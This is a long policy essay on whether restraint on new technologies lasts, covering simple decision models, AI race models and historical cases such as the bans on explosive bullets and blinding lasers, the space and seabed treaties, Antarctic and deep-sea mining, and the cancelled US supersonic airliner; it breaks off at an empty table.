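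Among the policies that do equally well in the worst case, this is the only one the regulator would never have a reason to replace later. That matters for whether restraint lasts, but the result covers only the risk that the regulator itself no longer wants to keep its rule. The model does not include lobbying or the possibility that the regulator is voted out.

Koh and Sanguanmoo say that the 2023 open letter asking for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, since further scaling taught people a great deal without causing significant harm. That outcome is fairly weak evidence that going ahead was the right decision, because in the two-period example early use turns out well four times in five even when q is zero.

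### "Adopt now, regulate later"

The models rest on very different assumptions about stopping a technology. Acemoglu and Lensman give each adopting sector a fixed chance of getting stuck with the technology, and Gans treats full reversibility and full irreversibility as separate cases. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the government can withdraw a product after a trial. In *Technology Speed Limits*, nobody can undo past growth, but the regulator can always prevent further growth. Wide use does not make the technology harder to stop in any of these models.

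If users and suppliers defend what they already have, q falls as adoption spreads. Callander (2025) makes this argument without equations in *Regulating AI*. He accepts Gans's premise that people learn mainly through use, but adds that the growth that produces this knowledge also makes the industry more powerful. Regulators therefore have to learn what to do before they lose the ability to do it. Callander suggests slowing that loss by giving authority to an independent agency early on, or by keeping the richest parts of the industry separate from the parts with the most jobs.

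The case for adopting now and regulating later depends on q, the probability that the government can stop the technology after a period of use. People are likely to overestimate q if they judge it by how easy restraint looks today. Suppose the probability is 0.9 before launch but falls to 0.3 after a period of use. Judged by the first figure, early use appears to be worth 1.8 × 0.9 = 1.62, about twice the value of waiting. It is actually worth 1.8 × 0.3 = 0.54, which is less than the value of waiting.

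Waiting has a similar weakness, because the calculation so far assumes that a government can always block a technology nobody is using yet. Let p be the probability that it succeeds. Waiting is then worth

0.8 + 0.2(1 − p)(−9) = 1.8p − 1,

and it beats early use only if p exceeds q by more than 0.56. If people fight for a benefit they expect as hard as for one they already have, p equals q, and early use is always better by exactly 1, the benefit from the first period. The timing claim is that p is larger than q. In this example it has to be much larger before waiting makes sense, but the required gap shrinks as the harm grows. With a harm of 100 instead of 10, a gap of about 0.05 is enough.

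So the case for waiting depends on how much harder it is to stop a technology already in use than to block it while its benefits are only promised. None of these models estimates that difference.

### Rivals

The models of waiting and learning above also assume that a single government decides for everyone, so they leave out any contest between states or firms to be first. Suppose two states face the technology in the original example, neither can stop it once it is in use, and any harm falls equally on both even if only one uses it. If both wait, each gets 0.8. If both use it immediately, each gets 0. If only one uses it immediately, that state gets 0 and the other gets −1, because the state that waits misses the first period's benefit and suffers the same harm. Each state therefore does better to wait if it trusts the other to wait, and otherwise to go ahead.

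Now suppose a state can also take a prize of 1 from its rival by being the only early user. Going first is now worth 1, more than the 0.8 from waiting together, so the states are in a prisoner's dilemma and both end up with 0. The information from waiting is as valuable as before, but a state that waits alone loses the prize to its rival.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this kind of rivalry between two firms that can speed up or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and if the leading firm gets ahead of it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing can't last, and the firms can hold each other to a safe pace out of self-interest. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Restraint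 is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies building the most capable AI. In the model, racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Under a common rule that maximizes their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to about 4 percent. The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the figures illustrate a mechanism and are not predictions. If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly, and most of the common rule's benefit may be lost.

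## Why did states ban some weapons before they had been used?

A *pre-emptive ban*, which lawyers also call *ex ante* regulation, prohibits a technology before anyone has deployed it or used it widely. Governments have seldom agreed to ban a weapon this way. Two of the best-known examples are the bans on explosive bullets in 1868 and on blinding lasers in 1995.

Realized value (R) was close to zero in both cases when governments acted, as the timing claim predicts. But neither weapon looked likely to win a war. If total value (V) was also low, the bans may have succeeded because governments gave up so little by agreeing to them.

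### Explosive and expanding bullets

In 1863 Russian engineers developed a small exploding bullet for destroying ammunition wagons. It went off only against a hard surface, but by 1867 they had a version that also exploded in soft tissue, sending gas and casing fragments through the victim's body. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, reports that the use of such bullets against people led Tsar Alexander II to call a conference. Armies had also fired them to judge distances in the mountains. So governments acted early, but not strictly before the weapon's first use.

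The conference produced the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which 19 states eventually joined. They gave up explosive and incendiary projectiles weighing less than 400 grams, a limit that covered rifle bullets but not artillery shells. According to the preamble, the only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's forces, and disabling as many men as possible is enough to achieve it. A weapon that needlessly worsens the suffering of men already disabled goes beyond that aim. An ordinary bullet usually puts a soldier out of the fight, so making it explode inside him adds a great deal of pain and little military advantage.

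Historians disagree about Russia's motives. Some think it feared an arms race that it couldn't afford. The Dutch lawyer Frits Kalshoven at first saw no self-interest in the proposal, but twelve years later he concluded that Russia had been worried about its own troops.

Britain relied on technology to make up for its small army, and it obtained a clause limiting the ban on explosive bullets to wars among the signatories. Most signatories were European, so Britain could still use the bullets in its colonial wars, which were many of the wars it fought.

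In the 1890s the British army found that its new Lee-Enfield rifle made small wounds that often failed to stop an attacker. A factory at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, began making a bullet that expanded inside the body. Older bullets were typically soft lead, which also tended to expand on impact, according to Finabel (2026), an organization for cooperation between European armies. Hard metal jackets had largely removed this effect, and the dum-dum bullet restored it.

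In 1898, critics in the British Parliament asked whether the bullet broke the St Petersburg Declaration. The government answered, correctly, that the bullet expanded and did not explode, but ministers found it harder to deny that it broke the spirit of the agreement. At The Hague the following year, supporters of a ban on expanding bullets reminded Britain that it had already accepted very similar language in 1868.

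Britain, with American support, argued that it needed expanding bullets against colonial opponents who kept charging after being hit. The two governments also predicted that armies would switch to larger bullets. Most other states adopted the ban anyway. Britain joined in 1907, and the United States never did, though it has said it would follow the rule in international wars.

Britain was already making the bullet and valued it in the field, and it fought hardest to keep it. That fits the timing claim, but it fits self-interest equally well, because other delegations expected the ban to hurt Britain and have little effect on their own countries. Britain accepted the ban eight years later. This ban, too, covered only wars among the parties, and Watts thinks that is probably why Britain could accept it. Its delegate had said in 1899 that the bullets were unnecessary in wars between "civilized"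 states, so Britain gave them up only where it had never claimed to need them. Its acceptance is therefore weak evidence that a state will give up realized value to protect its reputation.

### Blinding lasers

Armies began using lasers to measure distances in the mid-1960s and later used them to guide bombs and missiles. A laser aimed at a person's eye can destroy part of the retina in a fraction of a second. *Blinding Laser Weapons* (Peters, 1996) reports that American companies began developing lasers as battlefield weapons in the mid-1970s. Peters was a consultant to Human Rights Watch, which campaigned for a ban. By one estimate she cites, the United States had spent more than $400 million on these weapons by 1995 without fully fielding any.

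Sweden and Switzerland tried to have the use of lasers against people declared illegal at a Red Cross conference in 1986. A few states that wanted such weapons opposed the proposal, but most governments had never heard of them and took them for science fiction. Sweden then raised the matter at the United Nations and met the same indifference. This account comes from *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* by Doswald-Beck (1996), a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) who took part in the later negotiations.

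Campaigners for an early ban often struggle to show that a weapon is cruel, because it has no victims yet. In 1899 the American delegate Alfred Mahan objected to a ban on gas shells on the grounds that nobody had yet developed one, so nobody could prove that it was cruel.

The ICRC responded by holding four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991 to collect evidence. At the first, the experts considered whether armies were likely to acquire the weapons and whether the weapons would blind people. At the second, they studied the technology and the medicine. At the third, they compared blindness with other war injuries, because opponents of a ban were arguing that it is better to be blinded than killed. According to Peters, rifles and other conventional weapons kill only about a quarter of the people they hit, and half of wounded soldiers return to duty within fifty days, while blinded soldiers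 never do. At the fourth meeting, the experts disagreed about whether existing law already prohibited blinding, but most favoured a new treaty rule.

The ICRC also argued by analogy. In 1994 it published a short brochure called *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918 ... Lasers 1990s?*, whose cover showed soldiers blinded in the First World War. The comparison gave people something real to be horrified by and linked an unfamiliar device to a weapon most already despised. The political scientist Richard Price calls this technique *grafting*.

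Governments were by then preparing for a conference to review a 1980 treaty on conventional weapons. They mainly wanted to discuss landmines, and lasers got onto the agenda only because Sweden kept pressing for it. In January 1995, 25 countries supported a ban on lasers and only the United States opposed any ban. Since the conference was likely to require consensus, a single country could have blocked the ban.

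Doswald-Beck thinks news of two products helped the campaign, because officials could no longer assume that blinding lasers lay in the distant future. At an arms fair in spring 1995, the Chinese company Norinco offered a "Portable Laser Disturber" and promised in its sales leaflet that the device would "injure or dizzy" enemy eyes. The US army was about to buy the Laser Countermeasure System, a rifle-mounted laser. Its official purpose was to find and disable optical equipment, but it could permanently blind a person up to a kilometre away.

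Human Rights Watch published details of the American programmes in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the Secretary of Defense, William Perry, in July. On 31 August the army signed a $16.8 million contract for the first 75 units, including 25 for training. It planned to buy about 2,500. The next day the Pentagon announced that it prohibited lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently and supported negotiations for a ban. On 5 October it cancelled the programme. Perry had found little support for blinding among senior officers, and one of his officials said there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it.

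The cancellation is good evidence of a limit that constrained the army, because the army gave up a contract and a production plan. But the Pentagon acted eight days before the conference adopted the treaty and almost three years before the treaty took effect. The restraint came from an American decision made under pressure from the campaign, and the treaty's key wording was taken from the Pentagon's announcement.

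The timing also complicates the idea that weapons are easier to ban earlier. The proposal made no headway in 1986, when states had almost nothing to give up, but succeeded nine years later, when one product was on sale and another was under contract. The easiest time to ban the weapon seems to have been after it became credible but before any army relied on it.

### What the laser ban leaves legal

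The conference adopted the ban on 13 October 1995 as Protocol IV of the conventional weapons treaty. Article 1 prohibits armies from using laser weapons designed specifically to blind people permanently, even if the weapons also have other combat uses. The ban covers the naked eye and eyes behind ordinary glasses or contact lenses. Article 1 also bars states from transferring these weapons to anyone. Article 2 requires armies to take all feasible precautions against permanent blindness when they use other lasers. Article 3 exempts blindness that is a side effect of legitimate laser use, including use against optical equipment. Article 4 defines permanent blindness as an irreversible and seriously disabling loss of sight.

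The ICRC had proposed a simpler rule that banned blinding as a method of warfare. Britain and the United States objected that soldiers who blinded someone by accident with a range-finder might face war-crimes charges. Ten states also wanted to ban production, but four refused, arguing that a production ban would require inspections and that there was no time to negotiate them.

Armies may therefore still use range-finders, targeting lasers and *dazzlers*, which are meant to blind only temporarily. The exception for dazzlers is fairly awkward because, as Doswald-Beck notes, a laser strong enough to blind someone temporarily at one distance will blind permanently at a shorter one. The exemption for optical equipment has a similar problem. A beam aimed at binoculars leaves them intact and destroys the eyes of the person using them, and she argues that nobody could honestly call that a side effect.

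Within weeks, an American army lawyer argued in a memo that the protocol had outlawed only mass blinding, so a soldier could still blind an individual enemy. Two members of Congress complained. In May 1996, Perry rejected the lawyer's reading and said that the Pentagon did not intend to spend money on weapons it couldn't use.

The ban seems to have held since then, although the protocol has no inspection system. *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), counts 109 parties to the protocol by July 2023. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* (2015) states that nobody has ever produced blinding lasers or used them in armed conflict. The claim about production is too strong, since Norinco had offered one for sale, and Doswald-Beck mentions a laser that Britain put on warships in the early 1980s. The ICRC more carefully credits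 the protocol with prohibiting the weapons before their use became widespread.

Laser weapons have continued to develop outside the ban. Rahmi, Danial and Susanti examine how far the protocol's standards apply to the LY-1, a newer Chinese laser weapon. Article 1 prohibits a laser weapon only if its designers intended blinding to be one of its combat functions, so it doesn't prohibit a laser built only to shoot down drones, even if that laser could also blind a pilot.

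### Did the bans succeed because they were early?

In a 1928 book on aerial bombardment, Morton Royse proposed that states restrict a weapon roughly in inverse proportion to its effectiveness. Under this rule, V matters and R has no special importance. Explosive bullets and blinding lasers were easy to ban because states expected little from them, and states could have banned them later almost as easily.

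Campaigners' legal argument against explosive bullets and blinding lasers was that they caused unnecessary suffering, meaning suffering out of proportion to any military advantage. A weapon that wins battles is hard to condemn on this ground, however horrible its effects. So this argument will mostly lead to bans on weapons of low military value, whether the bans come before or after the weapons are used.

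The later history of explosive bullets also supports Royse. Armies found these bullets useful against aircraft and light vehicles, and the ban weakened for those uses. Draft rules for air warfare allowed them in the early 1920s, and several states later adopted exploding heavy machine-gun rounds that weigh far less than 400 grams. Governments reasoned that these rounds were lawful because they were designed to destroy equipment. The ban has lasted better for use against people, where an explosion adds little, though Watts describes continuing disputes over its scope.

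The negotiations over lasers allow an unusually close comparison, because the same governments considered several uses of one technology at the same time. They protected the range-finders and targeting lasers that armies used every day, and banned lasers designed to blind, which almost nobody used or wanted. The timing claim and Royse's rule would predict both results. But governments also exempted lasers for attacking optical equipment, which the United States had spent years developing and had not fully fielded. R was close to zero for these too. The hope that they would be useful was enough for an exemption, which favours the rival view that anticipated value alone can block restraint.

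The United States then cancelled its main weapon of this kind even though the exemption might have covered it, so the hope can't have been very strong. Human Rights Watch cites the laser ban as a model for a ban on autonomous weapons, but concedes that blinding lasers would not have been a "groundbreaking" addition to warfare.

Watts considers a much longer list of weapons and concludes that effectiveness may be the most important influence on whether states accept a limit. He finds that states have been somewhat more willing to restrict weapons they have not yet deployed, but he calls the connection tenuous. One reason is that governments are unlikely to deploy a weapon that plainly breaks the laws of war. Armies may therefore have already had doubts about an undeployed weapon, and those doubts would explain both the lack of use and the ban. States banned chemical weapons, which offered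 little advantage against prepared troops, even though they had been widely deployed. No specific ban on nuclear weapons, which seemed able to decide a war, has bound the nuclear powers.

The 1977 convention on environmental modification is a small test of the same point. It bans hostile changes to the environment that have "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects". Diplomats had in mind artificial earthquakes and tidal waves, which no army could produce, but they were also reacting to the United States' seeding of clouds over Vietnam and neighbouring countries from 1967 to 1972. The United States hoped that heavier rain would wash out North Vietnamese supply routes, but the seeding probably achieved little. The superpowers agreed to the convention fairly easily even though one of them had already used the technique, probably because neither expected it to be useful.

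### When an effective weapon wins support for a ban

Royse's rule treats effectiveness as a property of the weapon, but a government also cares about who will have it. Suppose a state would gain 10 from owning a new weapon and lose 12 if its rivals owned it too. The weapon is highly effective, yet the state would be better off by 2 under a ban that everyone obeyed. If the state expected to stay so far ahead that it would lose only 4 from its rivals' versions, the same ban would leave it worse off by 6.

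A weapon's high expected value can therefore lead states to support a ban as well as to oppose one. Britain is the clearest example. It refused to join the 1899 ban on bombing from the air, but by 1907 it wanted the ban extended because it feared that aircraft would threaten its naval supremacy. If Russia feared an arms race in 1868, it had a similar reason to propose banning a bullet that its own engineers had developed.

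Concern about rivals also helped persuade governments to ban blinding lasers. The ICRC warned that each would cost no more than an ordinary rifle, and its experts estimated that rich countries would keep their lead for 20 or 30 years at most. American troops depended heavily on binoculars and other optical devices, which concentrate a laser beam on the eye. The Marine Corps warned in one document that marines who looked towards the enemy through them risked permanent blindness. The United States had invested more in these weapons than most countries, but it also had a great deal to lose if they spread. In explaining the cancellation, the Pentagon's spokesman mentioned the chance to stop a dangerous new weapon from proliferating.

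This is an exception to Royse's rule, but probably a limited one. A state that fears falling behind can propose a ban and vote for it, but it can't make the likely winners agree. France, Germany and Italy had each made progress in aviation by 1907, and they opposed the extension that Britain wanted. The American reversal on lasers mattered so much because the United States was one of the leaders in the technology.

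### Can an early ban be useful even if it fails?

Some scholars of international law argue that an early ban is worth having even if it fails to restrain the weapon, because it can help later lawmakers. Once a weapon is subject to law, governments rarely stop regulating it altogether, and campaigners can use the old rule as a model for new ones.

Delegates relied on the ban on explosive bullets when they prohibited expanding bullets in 1899. Later treaties repeated its principle against causing unnecessary suffering, and American military lawyers still apply that principle when they review a new bullet. The 1980 conventional weapons treaty gave more practical help because it was designed to let states add new protocols. Sweden and the ICRC could therefore propose a laser ban as a protocol, without having to negotiate a whole treaty.

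The same effect is harder to show for failed bans. Nearly every failed ban resembles some later rule, but lawmakers might have written that rule anyway after seeing what the weapon did. Even if a failed ban influences the law decades later, it doesn't protect the people harmed in between. The argument, if right, supports passing laws early, but it doesn't show that early restraint is more likely to last, because states can keep a principle in law for a century while using the weapon it was meant to stop.

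## Do bans on exploiting space, the seabed and Antarctica last?

Between 1967 and 1991, governments agreed to limit weapons in space and on the ocean floor, and mining on the deep seabed, on the Moon and in Antarctica. Nobody had put a nuclear weapon in orbit or mined any of these places commercially by then, and as far as anyone knows, nobody has since. The realized value (R) of everything the agreements limited was therefore zero, and still is. These cases can show whether the prospect of profit alone is enough to end a limit, but not whether a limit survives once people are profiting from what it forbids.

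### Weapons in orbit and on the ocean floor

In 1957 the United States proposed international inspection of rocket tests. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, the Soviet Union refused because it was testing its first intercontinental missile and was about to launch its first satellite. Neither had yet improved Soviet security, so the government was protecting benefits it only expected. The Soviet Union later offered to keep space peaceful if the United States gave up its missile bases abroad, and dropped the condition after the two countries agreed in 1963 to a partial ban on nuclear tests.

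The Outer Space Treaty followed in 1967. Article IV bars states from putting nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on the Moon or anywhere else in space. It also forbids military bases, weapons tests and military manoeuvres on the Moon and other celestial bodies.

Both superpowers could have put a bomb in orbit by then, but they had little reason to. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about 90 minutes while the Earth turns beneath it, so a bomb on board would come within reach of a given target only a few times a day. A missile in a silo could hit the same target within about half an hour of an order, and it was easier to maintain. The treaty did not ban these missiles, because they cross space without entering orbit. It also did not ban conventional weapons in orbit or spy satellites, which both countries already relied on.

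From 1969 to 1983 the Soviet Union deployed a missile that came close to the treaty's limit. It could send a warhead into low orbit and bring it down before it completed a full orbit. The warhead could approach the United States from the south, away from most American radars. The US government decided that this did not break the treaty, because the warhead would not complete an orbit and the tests carried no nuclear weapon. Both governments therefore read the limit narrowly when one of them wanted a weapon close to it.

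The 1967 ban on placing nuclear weapons in orbit may now be facing a harder test. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon that it could place in orbit to destroy satellites. Russia denied this, but it vetoed a UN Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban. Such a weapon would have had few targets in 1967, but it is more attractive now because Western armies and economies depend on thousands of satellites.

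The Seabed Arms Control Treaty of 1971 bans states from fixing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction to the ocean floor, or building structures there specifically to store, test or use them. The text in the Observatoire des armements' *Treaty on the Prohibition of the Emplacement of Nuclear Weapons* exempts a coastal state within 12 miles of its own shore. The Federation of American Scientists records that the UN General Assembly approved the treaty by 104 votes to 2.

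The Soviet Union had first proposed banning every military use of the seabed. The United States refused, because it had laid lines of underwater microphones there to track Soviet submarines. The treaty permits both the microphones and submarines carrying nuclear missiles, even when the submarines rest on the bottom. The fixed launchers it bans would have been easier to find than submarines, so neither side gave up much.

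Both treaties have lasted for more than 50 years, but this is fairly weak evidence that early limits last. The superpowers wrote them to allow the military uses they valued, and the uses they banned were mostly of low value, as with explosive bullets and blinding lasers.

### Antarctic minerals

Governments first agreed to allow mining in Antarctica and then changed their minds. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 set aside the territorial claims of seven countries but did not mention minerals. After oil prices jumped in 1973, the treaty's members worried that a discovery would revive the quarrel over who owned the continent. In 1977 they agreed to hold off exploring while they negotiated rules. Supporters of the talks argued that agreement would be easier before anyone had found a deposit, because no country would yet know what it stood to lose.

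Members of the Antarctic Treaty completed the Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities in June 1988. It would have let companies with a sponsoring state prospect without permission. Before anyone could explore an area in detail or mine it, a commission of member states would have had to agree by consensus to open it, and a smaller committee would then have set the terms. The convention also required enough information to judge the environmental damage before any decision to go ahead.

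In practice the convention could not take effect unless all seven claimants ratified it, so each had a veto. In May 1989 the Australian prime minister, Bob Hawke, announced that Australia would not sign, and the French government soon joined him in calling for a ban on mining. People had become more aware of the danger after an Argentine supply ship spilled fuel off the Antarctic Peninsula in January and the tanker *Exxon Valdez* hit a reef in Alaska in March. Hawke also wanted environmentalists' votes at the next election, and in France the oceanographer Jacques Cousteau led a large petition against the convention.

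Australia also had a financial reason to reject the convention. It claims about two-fifths of Antarctica, and its treasurer, Paul Keating, objected that the convention would deny the country royalties from its own territory. So Australia was giving up a share of the proceeds that it already thought too small.

The gains were also a long way off. Suppose an Antarctic oil field would be worth $10 billion to its owner in 2048. Discounted at 5 percent a year, it was worth about $620 million in 1991 and about $3.4 billion in 2026, and it will be worth the full $10 billion in 2048. Total value (V) rises sixteenfold while R stays at zero. Governments may accept a limit because the gain is distant, then find the limit more expensive to keep simply because time has passed.

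Members of the Antarctic Treaty signed the Madrid Protocol in October 1991, and it took effect in January 1998. Article 7 bans any activity relating to mineral resources except scientific research. The ban has no expiry date, although people often say it expires in 2048. The states with voting rights under the treaty, called consultative parties, can change the protocol at any time if they all agree. From 14 January 2048, any one of them can also demand a conference to review how the protocol is working.

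That conference could adopt a change by a majority of the parties, including at least 20 (three-quarters) of the 26 states that were consultative parties in 1991. The change would take effect only after three-quarters of the consultative parties had ratified it, including all 26 from 1991. The conference also could not simply delete the ban, because Article 25 keeps it in place until there are binding rules for deciding whether mining is acceptable and on what conditions. Those rules must protect the interests of the claimant states.

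Negotiators added a way to withdraw after the United States refused to accept an earlier draft without one. If the conference adopts a change that has not taken effect three years later, any party may give notice and leave the protocol two years after giving it. Even if a conference adopted a change in 2048, nobody could leave by this route before 2053. A state could not use the route at all unless 20 of the 1991 group voted for a change.

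Although Congress had prohibited Americans from mining in Antarctica only the year before, the US government delayed the protocol to preserve a chance of mining there half a century later. Even a remote benefit therefore had some influence on its position.

The ban probably hasn't stopped much so far, because extracting oil or metal in Antarctica would likely have lost money anyway. Russia has surveyed the surrounding seabed for rock that may hold oil. Russia says this is scientific research, which Article 7 allows, but critics suspect that it is prospecting.

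### Deep-sea mining

Potato-sized lumps of rock called nodules lie on the floor of the Pacific and contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. In the 1960s promoters predicted that companies would soon be mining them at great profit. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) made the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, and its minerals, "the common heritage of mankind". No state may claim any of it, and the convention's members must share the financial benefits of mining. Companies need a contract from the International Seabed Authority (ISA) to mine there, so the convention restricts mining but does not ban it.

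The 1982 text also capped production, partly to protect countries that mined the same metals on land. It required companies to sell their technology to the Enterprise, a mining business the ISA would run. Each applicant had to propose two sites of similar value so that the ISA could reserve one for the Enterprise or developing countries. The United States voted against the convention, and most other industrial countries delayed joining.

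In 1994 governments rewrote these terms. They dropped the production cap and the forced sales of technology, released states from any duty to fund the Enterprise's first mine, and let industrial countries block decisions in the ISA's Council. The US government signed the new agreement, but the Senate never approved it.

Governments had weakened the limit within twelve years, before anyone had mined commercially. This counts against the idea that restraint lasts longer when R is zero. But hopes of profit can't fully explain the change, because by then metal prices had been lower than hoped and most companies had lost interest. Governments also wanted the rich countries to join.

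More than 30 years later, members have still not agreed on rules for mining. The Research Institute for Sustainability's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026) reports that the ISA has not authorized any mining and that talks on the rules will continue into 2027. The ISA has issued 31 exploration contracts, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026).

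The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) counts 46 countries that want a moratorium or a precautionary pause on seabed mining. It also reports that many contractors have spent much less on exploration than they planned, which they blame on the lack of rules. This suggests that the lack of rules is already holding them back, though a company with a weak business case might give the same excuse.

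The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, has tried hardest to get past the limit. In 2021 Nauru, which sponsors one of its subsidiaries, used a clause in the 1994 agreement that gave the ISA two years to finish the rules. The deadline passed without them. In March 2025 the company announced that it would apply to the United States instead, under a 1980 American law. A month later, in *Executive Order 14285*, Trump (2025) told officials to speed up licences and permits for mining beyond national jurisdiction. The order cites benefits that are all still anticipated: national security, a supply of metals that foreign adversaries don't control, and countering China's growing influence over the seabed.

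In 2025, 43 years after the convention was adopted, a major government invited companies to mine without the ISA's permission. The roughly four years from 2021, when a company was pressing to mine, are a better guide to how long the convention holds under pressure, because hardly anyone was ready to mine for most of the time before that.

The ISA has responded cautiously. Its secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, called any unilateral mining a violation of international law. The ISA opened an inquiry into whether contractors had broken their obligations, and two subsidiaries of The Metals Company brought cases against the ISA. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) reports that an international tribunal issued interim orders on 18 July 2026 without deciding who was right.

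That same month the Council extended the exploration contract of one of the subsidiaries, Nauru Ocean Resources. Several governments insisted that the extension did not prejudge the inquiry. Greenpeace complained that data from this contract had helped the parent company apply to the United States (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2026). Applications outside the ISA system also overlap with about 80,000 square kilometres of seabed reserved for the Enterprise.

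The Metals Company had not received an American licence for international waters by the start of December 2026. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which issues the licences, had certified an exploration application from the company's American subsidiary, a step that comes before a licence. Conservation groups sued on 30 September, arguing that NOAA had withheld documents from the public, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). In November the company said it expected a decision on its licence and mining permit by mid-December. Its shares rose 13 percent that morning, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Investors already stood to lose money from a refusal, although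 the company had not begun commercial mining.

The government is also leasing seabed in waters under American control, where the ISA has no authority. In November it held its first auction, for seabed off American Samoa, even though a judge had found that regulators broke wildlife law (Euronews, *US auctions first ever deep-sea mining leases, ignoring court ruling*, 2026). One company bid $6 million for 31.5 million acres, or about 19 cents an acre (Tomassoni, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, 2026). The low price suggests that bidders expected little from the leases or doubted they would survive.

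At the end of the month, Common Dreams' *After First Deep-Sea Mining Auction* (2026) reported that a federal court had halted the administration's Pacific mining plans under the Endangered Species Act. That law, which Congress passed in 1973 to protect wildlife in general, has for now restrained the US government more effectively than the treaty written for the seabed.

### The Moon Agreement

In December 1979 the UN General Assembly adopted an agreement that applied the common-heritage principle to the Moon and the other bodies of the solar system. Article 11 bars anyone from owning minerals still in the ground. It also commits members to set up a system for managing and sharing the minerals when mining "is about to become feasible". American diplomats, who had helped write the agreement, maintained that it would not ban mining in the meantime.

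The L5 Society, a small American group that hoped to build space colonies out of lunar material, lobbied against the Moon Agreement, and the US Senate never voted on it. The Soviet Union and China did not join. The agreement now has 17 members, after Saudi Arabia left in 2024, and none of them has launched its own astronauts.

Diplomats finished the Moon Agreement seven years after the last astronauts had left the Moon, when nobody was close to mining it. The opponents had no profits to defend, so anticipated value was enough to defeat the agreement. Many of them also disliked the principle of sharing and feared that it would set a precedent for the seabed.

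States also lost nothing by refusing to join the Moon Agreement. The Outer Space Treaty forbids states to claim the Moon but does not clearly forbid them to take minerals from it. A country that stayed out of the Moon Agreement kept that freedom, and in 2015 the US Congress gave American companies the right to own whatever they extract in space.

### Why some limits held and others did not

| Limit | Who expected to gain | How soon | Leaving or changing it |
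|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons in orbit and on the seabed | The superpowers, though not much | Immediately | One year's notice for space, three months' for the seabed |
| Antarctic mining | Claimant states and mining companies | Decades away | Very hard before 2048 and still hard afterwards |
| Deep-sea mining | Industrial states and mining companies | Soon in the 1970s, remote by 1994, soon again by 2025 | Members can leave on one year's notice; the United States never joined |
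| Mining on the Moon | Space enthusiasts, later companies | Unknown | Members can leave on one year's notice; the main space powers never joined |

R was zero for every limit in the table, so it can't explain why some held better than others. Difficulty of exit doesn't explain much either, since the Outer Space Treaty is among the easiest to leave and has lasted 59 years. Expected value explains more. The weapons bans held while the banned weapons seemed nearly useless, and the seabed rules came under attack when companies and the US government thought mining was close. This supports the rival view that people will fight a limit for benefits they have yet to receive.

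Antarctica and the Moon are harder to explain in this way. Mining was a distant prospect in both places, yet governments banned it in Antarctica and refused even to promise to share the proceeds from the Moon. The Antarctic ban had popular support, and campaigners could point to recent oil spills, while few people were worried about damage to the Moon.

The United States, Russia and China all belong to the Madrid Protocol, which bans mining in Antarctica, and any one of them can block a change to it. But the United States could stay outside the agreements on the Moon and the deep seabed and still claim the right to mine there. An early limit is much weaker when the country most likely to exploit the technology has never accepted it, even if that country would have given up little by joining at the start.

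## Why did the United States cancel its supersonic airliner?

In March 1971 the US Congress stopped funding a supersonic airliner. The government had spent nearly $1 billion on the aircraft, and none had flown. Realized value (R) was zero, as it was for mining in Antarctica, but the expected gains were much closer to being realized. Boeing was preparing two prototypes, airlines had reserved places in the delivery queue, and three presidents had supported the project.

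Congress withdrew the airliner's subsidy without banning the aircraft. Boeing was free to finish it with private money, but no investor took over the project. This suggests investors expected little from it, so low total value (V) may explain the cancellation better than timing does.

### From Kennedy's announcement to the last vote

In June 1963 Pan American ordered six Concordes, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France were developing together. The next day President Kennedy announced that the United States would build a better one. Under his terms, as described in *Congress and the supersonic transport, 1960-1971* (Bell, 1974), manufacturers would pay 25 percent of the development cost, the government would pay no more than $750 million, and the project would end if the aircraft proved unprofitable. The manufacturers thought their share was too large for such a risky project, and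 in 1964 the Johnson administration agreed that the government would pay 90 percent.

Concorde's aluminium body limited it to a little over twice the speed of sound. The American airliner would have a titanium skin, fly at nearly three times the speed of sound, and carry 298 passengers to Concorde's 128. Boeing won the contract at the end of 1966 with a design whose wing pivoted in flight. Pilots would spread the wing for take-off and landing, when an aircraft needs more lift, and sweep it back for supersonic flight.

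Boeing gave up the pivoting wing in 1968 because the pivots and the structure around them made the aircraft too heavy to carry a profitable load. By then, Concorde was due to enter service in 1972 and Boeing's aircraft no earlier than 1978, according to American Heritage's *Why America Has No Concorde Jet*.

Airlines had ordered 122 of the American aircraft, according to HistoryLink, an online history of Washington State, but these orders committed them to very little. In 1963 TWA and Pan American reserved 21 between them for $100,000 per aircraft, while later estimates of the full price ran up to $60 million. Bell reports that most airlines were lukewarm because they had only recently begun to make money from their new subsonic jets.

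Congress approved the funds easily until 1970, when opinion changed within a few months.

| Date | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
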